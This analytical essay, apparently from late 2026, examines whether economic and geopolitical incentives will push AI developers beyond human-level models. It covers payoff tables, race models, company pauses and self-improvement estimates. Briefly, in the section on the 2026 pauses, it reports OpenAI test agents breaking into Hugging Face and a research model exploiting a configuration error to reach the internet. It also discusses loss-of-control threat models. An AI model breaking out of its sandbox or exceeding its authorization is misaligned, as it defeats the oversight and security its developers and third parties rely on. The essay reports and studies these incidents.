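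Rivals that catch up quickly can either weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to train again. Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to train and earns its developer $1 billion a month, after running costs, until rivals catch up, and $200 million a month after that. Without the new model, the developer earns $800 million a month from its old one if it has no rivals, but only $200 million if rivals have already matched it. Over six months, it earns the following.

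| Situation | If it trains the new model | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals | $3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Rivals match the new model after six months | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Rivals match the new model after two months | −$0.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The monopolist shouldn't train the new model, because the model would mostly replace sales the monopolist already has. The developer whose rivals need six months to catch up should train it, because its old model no longer earns much. If the rivals need only two months, training doesn't pay. For training to pay, the new model has to stay ahead for at least three and three-quarter months, which is close to Epoch's estimate of the average lag. With real costs and earnings, the threshold could be much shorter or longer.

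Anthropic's sales are consistent with a strong incentive to keep training. According to the prospectus, as quoted by OnlyCFO, models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Other software companies can often sell a product for years after developing it, but Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to sustain its sales. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of the year would have been about 55% if half of its research and development spending counted as a cost of serving customers. However, revenue wouldn't necessarily have fallen by 80% without the new models. Upgrades often cost nothing extra, so many customers who switched might otherwise have kept using the old models.

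In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong sees signs of a commodity market in AI and expects the money to go to companies that fit AI to a customer's own data and procedures. He relies on a claim that the best model's lead over the pack has shrunk from 26% to 6%, but as noted earlier, such percentages mean little. Anthropic's accounts are also evidence against his view, because they show it keeping 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and makers of a commodity rarely keep that much. But Anthropic says demand exceeds its computing capacity, so some of that margin may come from a chip shortage and could disappear when more chips arrive.

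Followers may affect only part of the market. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article about research by Alex Smolin, predicts that customers who get little value from AI will take cheap open models, while those who get the most will keep paying for premium ones. Developers will have to lower prices for the customers in between. As open models improve, the customers willing to pay a premium will increasingly be those with the hardest work, and a developer can keep them only by staying well ahead on that work. The number of such customers matters more to its decision whether to train a stronger model than the size of the whole market does.

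### Concorde and chess engines

Airlines gave up Concorde's extra speed because it cost too much. Concorde cut the journey from London to New York from about seven hours to three and a half, but it carried only about 100 passengers and used several times as much fuel per person as a jumbo jet. Its sonic boom also kept it from flying at full speed over most land. The British and French governments paid to develop it, and only 14 carried paying passengers. British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde in many years, but fares never came close to repaying the development cost.

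AI shares some of these conditions. Larger models cost more to train and run, and cheaper ones are good enough for many customers, just as a slower flight is for most travellers. A developer's revenue may cover the cost of serving customers but not the cost of developing the next model. But Concorde's makers could spread their costs over only a few aircraft, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model to millions of customers. Supersonic flight also stayed expensive, while the cost of AI at any given quality has fallen quickly.

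Chess engines kept improving long after they overtook the world champion, although few players need an engine better than one that already beats every human. The extra strength could never have paid for billion-dollar training runs. Engines improved anyway because each improvement cost very little and anyone could tell from the results whether it worked. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is free, and volunteers write its code and donate computer time to test each change over thousands of games.

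AI resembles chess most closely in mathematics and programming, where new versions are easy to test, and in open models, which anyone can build on. Unlike a chess engine, a frontier model costs more than any group of volunteers could pay.

Today's most expensive training could still become cheap. At the rates Hao and Merrill use, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about three-quarters each year. A training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $590 million in two years and $35 million in four. If customers won't pay enough for a far-superhuman model to justify spending $10 billion on training, they may still pay enough to justify $590 million or $35 million. Low demand would then delay such a model rather than prevent it, as long as costs kept falling. But costs might fall more slowly if developers cut back on research, because some improvements in training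 methods come from research that pays for itself only if the next model does.

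## Competition between companies and states, and what restrains it

Customers who want a stronger model only for their own work can wait until it gets cheap, but those with rivals often can't, because a model gives them no advantage once their rivals have it too. They pay for positional value, the value of being better than a rival, where one side's gain is partly the other's loss. Human level isn't a natural stopping point here, because two rivals that both have human-level AI can each still gain from having something better.

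### What a small lead is worth

Suppose that in the earlier $10 million lawsuit, equally good AI systems give each side an even chance of winning, and a slightly better system raises its user's chance to 55%. The upgrade is worth $500,000 to its user and costs the opponent the same amount. If it sells for $100,000, both sides will buy it and their chances will return to 50%. The developer will have earned $200,000, and the court will have gained little except somewhat better arguments. Both sides will then have the same reason to buy the next upgrade. They will stop only when an upgrade costs more than $500,000 or no longer affects who wins, for example because the case depends on a document that neither side disputes.

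Traders are in a similar position. If news makes a $100 share worth $101, the first trader to understand it can buy from people who haven't yet, but by the time the next trader acts, the price has already changed. A bank might pay a lot for AI that can analyze news a second faster, even though the rest of society benefits only from the price being corrected slightly earlier.

Cyber security is only partly positional. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, so a slightly better model can decide whether a break-in succeeds. But when defenders find a flaw first, everyone who uses the software benefits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents found a dangerous bug in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and that corrected versions have since been released. Secret discoveries are more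 positional. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, unreleased models at Anthropic found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack takes too much computing to be practical, but a government that found a practical one could read its rivals' messages for as long as it kept the discovery secret.

A state that loses a war may stop existing, so even a small military lead can be worth more than any commercial one. But greater intelligence is only one way to get a lead. An army might also get ahead by running ten times as many copies of a human-level system, and a bank might do so with faster chips. Rivals have reason to pay for more intelligence only where it is the cheapest way to win or where extra copies can't replace it.

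Competition may also make buyers less cautious. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to companies that let AI make decisions, because AI will eventually decide faster and better. A company under this pressure might buy a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, which would weaken one reason to expect development to stop.

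A small lead can earn a large reward even when customers aren't competing with each other. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). Ten mediocre concerts don't make up for one great one, and recordings let the best singer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. Suppose a million listeners each buy one of two $10 recordings, and all of them value the better one 50 cents more. The better singer earns $10 million and the other nothing, although listeners gain only $500,000 from the difference in quality. The other singer can win them over only by charging less than $9.50.

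AI models are as easy to copy as recordings, yet in 2025 many customers stayed with cheap models, and customers rarely switched developers when a rival released a new model. Rosen's theory therefore explains why companies want the best model, but it overstates how much of the market a slightly better one has gained so far.

### When two companies can both stop

Suppose two companies have human-level AI and each earns $10 billion a year from it. Going further costs a company $4 billion a year. If only one goes further, it takes $8 billion in profit from the other by offering a better model. If both do, neither takes any profit from the other. The table gives the yearly profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

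| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A goes on | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

The two companies are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer stopping together to going on together, but each earns more by going on, whatever the other does. If B stops, A earns 14 by going on and 10 by stopping. If B goes on, A earns 6 by going on and 2 by stopping. The same is true for B, so both go on, and each earns 6 instead of the 10 they would earn if both stopped.

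Changes to the payoffs can make stopping stable, meaning neither company would gain by continuing alone. The next table shows A's profit from each choice.

| Change | If B stops, A earns | If B goes on, A earns | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 by stopping, 14 by going on | 2 by stopping, 6 by going on | Both go on |
| A lead takes only 3 from the rival | 10 by stopping, 9 by going on | 7 by stopping, 6 by going on | Both stop |
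| Each developer pays 5 for the harm it risks | 10 by stopping, 9 by going on | 2 by stopping, 1 by going on | Both stop |
| Any development risks a disaster that costs both companies 6 | 10 by stopping, 8 by going on | −4 by stopping, 0 by going on | Both stop or both go on |

A company with a lead might take less from a rival if the companies agreed to share their profits, or if followers could copy every improvement within weeks. Once a lead is worth less than the $4 billion it costs, companies that have all stopped have no financial incentive to resume alone.

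Making developers pay for harm also restrains them, as long as they expect to pay more than $4 billion a year. That may not be possible for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $300 billion expects to pay only $3 billion, so it continues development. A government could close this gap by requiring insurance or regulating development directly.

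The shared disaster has a different effect because it hurts both companies no matter who causes it. If B continues anyway, A can't avoid the danger by stopping and would only lose its customers. But if A trusts B to stop, A does better by stopping too. Economists call this a trust dilemma. In this example, A should stop only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to stop.

Companies that compete year after year can also threaten to retaliate if one breaks an agreement to stop. If A breaks it, A gains $4 billion that year but loses $4 billion in every later year in which B also continues. Breaking the agreement then pays only if A cares little about later years or B takes a long time to notice. The threat also fails if a short lead could end the competition permanently, as some people expect of superintelligence (AI far beyond human level).

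### A model of careless racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a strong incentive to be first affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

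A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each team chooses a safety level of

s = µ/(en)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety. Armstrong and his colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a µ of 2, they give the following chances of disaster.

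| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, so it can be careful if it is far ahead but has to take risks if it is barely ahead. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell when the race is close.

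Adding teams doesn't always raise the chance of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When µ is 10 and e is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The AI industry in 2026 is closest to the model's public-information case, because companies publish their test results and can try each other's products. The model covers only what teams know about capability, but knowing that a rival takes proper precautions could also make an agreement easier to keep. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and mergers as ways out of the race, but the teams in their model can't choose to leave it. The model can therefore show how carelessly companies might build far-superhuman AI, but not whether they would build it.

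### Why rival states might hold back

Many people who want the United States to race for superintelligence believe that the first country to get it will be able to defeat every other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that this belief is a reason not to race. For the sake of argument, they assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments care most about survival, and then work out what follows.

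A country that expects a rival's AI system to bring complete military dominance has reason to attack the rival's data centres before the system is ready. If the system is powerful enough to defeat any army, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. Even if its makers kept control, a few people would have enough power to overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

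Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than 1/9. This requires much less trust than the two companies needed.

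That low threshold comes from the invented payoffs, in which winning the race is worth only a fifth as much as avoiding it. A government that saw less danger would need more trust, and one that saw very little danger would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman describe how a cautious country could still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If U.S. leaders consider both outcomes equally terrible, they will build it. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse their decision.

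Countries often reject inspections because the inspectors might learn other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, since a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. That separation looks doubtful as of late 2026, because the companies with the most capable models use the same chips for training and for serving customers. Inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run apart from ordinary business.

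The argument also depends on a sudden jump in military power. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improves gradually, other countries will probably keep up and nobody will gain a decisive advantage. In that case, their argument gives countries less reason to race or to hold back, but companies will still want to sell better models.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint whose authors include Aguirre, look for the conditions in which a pause would be in a country's own interest. Two countries can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause for long enough to make development as safe as possible. Let the value of winning safely be 1, the value of losing safely be 0, and the cost of a catastrophe be C. If two equally capable countries both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, which is worth 0.5. If racing alone guaranteed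 victory, it would be worth

0.85 − 0.15C

A pause is then better only if C is more than about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. This simplified calculation leaves out uncertainty about who would win. In the full model, that uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, as does a smaller prize for the winner.

Roussel and colleagues find that countries are most likely to race when they are nearly equal. If one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other keeps going in the hope of overtaking it. They argue that polls and expert statements show growing fear of losing control of AI, which makes a pause more likely, but concede that the room for one still appears limited. A pause in their model is also temporary, and it makes the arrival of superintelligence safer without preventing it.

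### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). Competition removed a restraint the company had placed on itself, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict for a close race.

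The pauses later in the year mostly followed accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026) reports that the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's "OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns" reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after cutting the models off from the internet and fixing flaws that its own agents had found.

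Both pauses were for safety, and both only delayed training. They also made commercial sense, since few companies want to buy an agent that might break into other people's computers. In terms of the payoff table, the developer bore some of the danger.

Safety concerns kept OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, but customers soon had a better model than before. OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it was doing. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it beat the previous public version, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2% on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark at less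 than a third of the cost.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied a safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and it is moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, on top of the dozens already moved. Smaller experiments are continuing, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

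A six-week delay is a real setback when the typical lead lasts only about seven weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial, as American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day, after falling the week before. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company.

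A company can therefore choose caution without an agreement, at least for a few weeks. That is evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which no company would ever stop alone. But Anthropic and OpenAI both intended to continue, and neither gave up on reaching any level of capability. A company would lose far more by pausing for several years, and no leading developer has tried that.

### Promises between companies

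In September, Amodei had called for a slower pace in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, even if it meant slower growth. Such coordination could raise the payoffs in the table from 6 each to 10 each.

It was also the kind of coordination competition law exists to prevent. If two companies agree not to improve their products, they may save billions while their customers get worse products for the same price. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google that same month, using the companies' public statements as evidence. The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made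 illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

Endorsing an idea in public isn't necessarily an agreement, so the suit may fail. Even so, it gives developers a reason to keep going, because companies that slow down together may be liable for damages.

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development" (September 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no legal penalty for companies that ignore it, and puts no limit on how capable a model can be. It might still make dangerous behaviour easier to spot, which could lead to more delays like those of 2026. By early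 December, according to Ya Libnan, the calls for restraint had produced no new laws.

In his second essay, published with the announcement of Anthropic's delay, Amodei asks Congress for laws that would apply to every developer. He wants AI companies to host outside evaluators and the government to have the power to stop training or block a release. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

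The waiting period would slow progress but not limit how far it goes. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 180 days. If it couldn't do any useful work on the next generation during the wait, each generation would take 240 to 270 days. Ten generations would then take about seven years instead of five. In practice, the company could do some of the work with older models, so the delay would be shorter.

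A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. They argued that even a perfectly obedient system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. This is close to the argument for stopping while experts can still check AI's work. However, developers could cross each limit after showing that their safeguards were good enough, so the plan might also be only a series of delays.

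David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford audits and evaluators more easily than startups. The payoff table supports part of his suspicion, since both companies would earn more if a law made them stop. But companies that sincerely feared their own models would want the same law, because none of them could rely on the others to stop without it. Their support for regulation is therefore weak evidence about their motives. Anthropic's decision to delay its own model is somewhat better evidence, since the delay doesn't restrain its rivals.

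### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share ways to test advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they will keep competing for supremacy.

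After the meeting, Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. This agreement is coordination between states for safety, but it restricts how armies use AI, not how capable AI becomes. An army could keep the promise while using a far-superhuman system to advise a general, though the general might find it hard to reject advice that nobody could check.

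In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. His government is more willing to restrict China. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected. Unlike the accord or the talks, these rules have the force of law and could directly limit what some developers train, but they apply to only one side of the race.

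Amodei supports three bills that would tighten such restrictions further. The race models partly support his position, because a leader with a larger lead can take more care. But they also show that restrictions could backfire, because restrictions may increase enmity, which makes racers take more risks, and because a country that has fallen behind may keep going while the leader pauses.

The talks could eventually make a mutual pause possible if they gave each government a way to check on the other. The plans Bessent described include sharing test methods and reporting accidents, but not inspecting each other's training runs. Either government could therefore train a stronger model during a pause without the other finding out in time to respond.

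## AI research as a use for the strongest models, and forecasts of what follows human level

Developers also use their own models, and a better model can help them build the next one. They may therefore want more ability than anyone outside the company would pay for. Suppose a developer with a human-level system could train a stronger one for $2 billion, but outside customers would pay only $1 billion more for it. Sales alone would not justify training it. But suppose the developer also spends $10 billion a year on research, and the stronger model would make that research 20% more productive. The same progress would then cost about $8.3 billion, and the $1.7 billion saved in a year, added to the $1 billion from customers, would more than cover the cost of training.

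In the terms used earlier, if B is what the developer saves on later research, a stronger model pays when

s × (V₂ − V₁) + B > C

The saving B can't replace outside demand forever, because it has value only if the developer wants the results of the later research. If nobody would ever pay for anything beyond human level, a series of models that each helped build the next would cost money and never earn any. A developer might still go further by accident, since research that makes a human-level system cheaper, which customers do want, can also make it more capable. Using AI for research mainly lowers the cost of each step, so weaker demand can justify it.

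### A chain reaction of improvements

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would build a better machine, which would build a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good considered this unquestionable. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats it as a question about returns on investment, asking how much further improvement follows when AI's work improves AI.

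Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics to describe the possible answers. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If we use k for the further improvement that follows from each unit of improvement in AI, one initial unit leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below one. With a k of 0.5 the total is 2, and with a k of 0.9 it is 10. If k is one or more, the total has no limit, and improvements continue without any help from outside.

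The delay between one improvement and the next matters as much as k. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first man-made chain reaction in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few neutrons came out late; without them, the same k would have made it double every tenth of a second. For AI, a software change can take effect within days, while an improvement that requires a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky stresses that the uranium example is only an illustration and doesn't show how AI will behave.

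Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below one because each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy, and AI might not be worth using for most skilled work. In "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it has roughly been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above one. As evidence for this last scenario, he notes that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the step before. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", and the evidence comes from natural selection, where the difficulties may be very different from those engineers face.

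People who expect AI to level off could accept either of the first two scenarios. If k is well below one, AI research adds little to what customers want. If k is slightly above one, AI could pass human level slowly enough for demand, regulation and caution to affect how far it advances.

### Measuring the loop today

Yudkowsky left the size of k as an open problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate it from data. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of three quantities:

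k = (return to research) × (ability gained from better algorithms) × (research gained from ability)

The return to research is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Efficiency doubles when a developer can reach the same ability with half the computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about one. They also find that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

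If the return to research is one, those 4.5 points have to double research productivity to produce the next doubling of efficiency, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if the newer model made its research 15% more productive than the older one did.

The evidence for the real figure is poor. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider fourfold very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on inputs other than people's work, so total research output would rise by less than the engineers' productivity.

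The table shows what different gains over those 16 points would imply. The last column assumes that k stays constant and that staff and computing keep growing as before.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | k | Eventual rate of progress compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.16 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 8 times | 0.84 | 6.4 times |
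| 12 times | 1.01 | keeps accelerating |

Even a loop that can't sustain itself could therefore be very valuable to a developer. With a k of 0.56, progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as it would be if AI did no research. A company four months ahead of its rivals would have good reason to pay for that speedup.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, k would now be about 1.1.

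Acceleration might also be temporary. If software already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can double its speed only once. Experiments could become a bottleneck too, because AI that designs them faster doesn't make the chips run them faster. In 2024, about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

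### A loop that improves only some skills

Skills that help with AI research may not be the ones customers need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue. A developer's models could become much better at making code run faster while hardly improving at running a hospital.

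As with AI's progress so far, the narrow skills would probably be those where a computer can check the answer. A strong research loop could therefore produce AI that is far superhuman in a few fields but not on most tasks. For the other tasks, someone would still have to pay for data and experience from hospitals, law firms and factories. However, AI systems with these narrow skills might discover a much better way for models to learn from little experience, and their other skills could then catch up quickly.

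In a second loop, better models bring in more revenue from customers, which pays for more computing, which makes the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening within AI companies, and Anthropic's accounts support their view. This loop is slower because the company has to sell the models and then wait for data centres. It also depends on outside demand, so it would weaken if customers were content with human-level AI.

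### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. In most models, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

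In his model, people and AI share a set of tasks that all need each other, as in Jones's model of research. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of work the AI systems can do, measured in researchers, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Research output can't exceed either of two limits:

L + X and L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Sigma (σ) measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The first limit is the total workforce. The second comes from the tasks that only people can do, and it rises as those tasks become fewer. The table gives research output relative to what the human researchers would achieve alone.

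| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce equal to the human one | 10 times as large | 100 times as large | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 366 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, expanding its workforce from 10 to 100 times the size of the human workforce raises output only from 4.3 to 5.5, because the people doing the other half can't keep up. If the AI workforce is only as large as the human one, learning to do more tasks adds nothing, because the same computing power has to cover more work. Greater capability raises the maximum research output, but the developer needs greater efficiency to approach that maximum.

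Acceleration lasts only if both kinds of progress are fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Efficiency meets this condition if it at least doubles each time the total amount of past research doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown at a rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, where a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, so each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough.

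Tadepalli estimates that the equivalent ratio for capability is 3.45. He uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining research work. The assumption about which tasks AI can do is strong, given how much worse AI does inside companies than on METR's benchmark. But capability would grow too slowly only if the true ratio were less than a third of his estimate.

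Tadepalli then varies all the inputs at random within the range of published estimates. Both conditions hold in 49% of the 200,000 combinations. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs come from weak data about the past. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the slower of the two in 80% of the combinations. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten, and learning the true rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. At his central estimate, lowering the efficiency ratio by about 6% would prevent the explosion. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, which may be the most serious bottleneck.

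Tadepalli's central estimates are slightly above the threshold, while those of Cunningham and colleagues are below it. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, when people still did much of the research, whereas Tadepalli calculates what would eventually happen if past rates of improvement continued and people's share of the tasks kept shrinking. So the loop could be below the threshold today and still pass it later.

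In Tadepalli's model, the loop can run without AI that is more intelligent than people. The model measures capability only by tasks that people can already do, and it treats AI that does a task brilliantly the same as AI that does it adequately at a lower cost. An explosion of this kind could therefore begin with a huge number of cheap AI researchers at human level. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out AI with better judgment than any human about which research to pursue, which other forecasters consider very important. A developer has a direct reason to want superhuman quality if such judgment matters, but otherwise may get more from making human-level researchers cheaper.

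### What Anthropic reports about its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

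According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, which it sorted into categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how automated it was. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks are left.

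If the roughly one quarter of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would also have to cut the time for the remaining tasks by about a third. Human review may also slow the tasks that Claude leads. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking Claude's code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

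Anthropic's own assessment of its research speed fits this arithmetic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report describes research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Anthropic perhaps has the best data on using AI for AI research, and it has seen rapid automation without a sustained doubling of progress.

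Outsiders dispute how close that doubling is. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain in staff productivity about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. If Redwood Research is right, a true fourfold gain would already come close to doubling progress. Anthropic sees no doubling, so either staff overestimate how much AI helps them or faster staff spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

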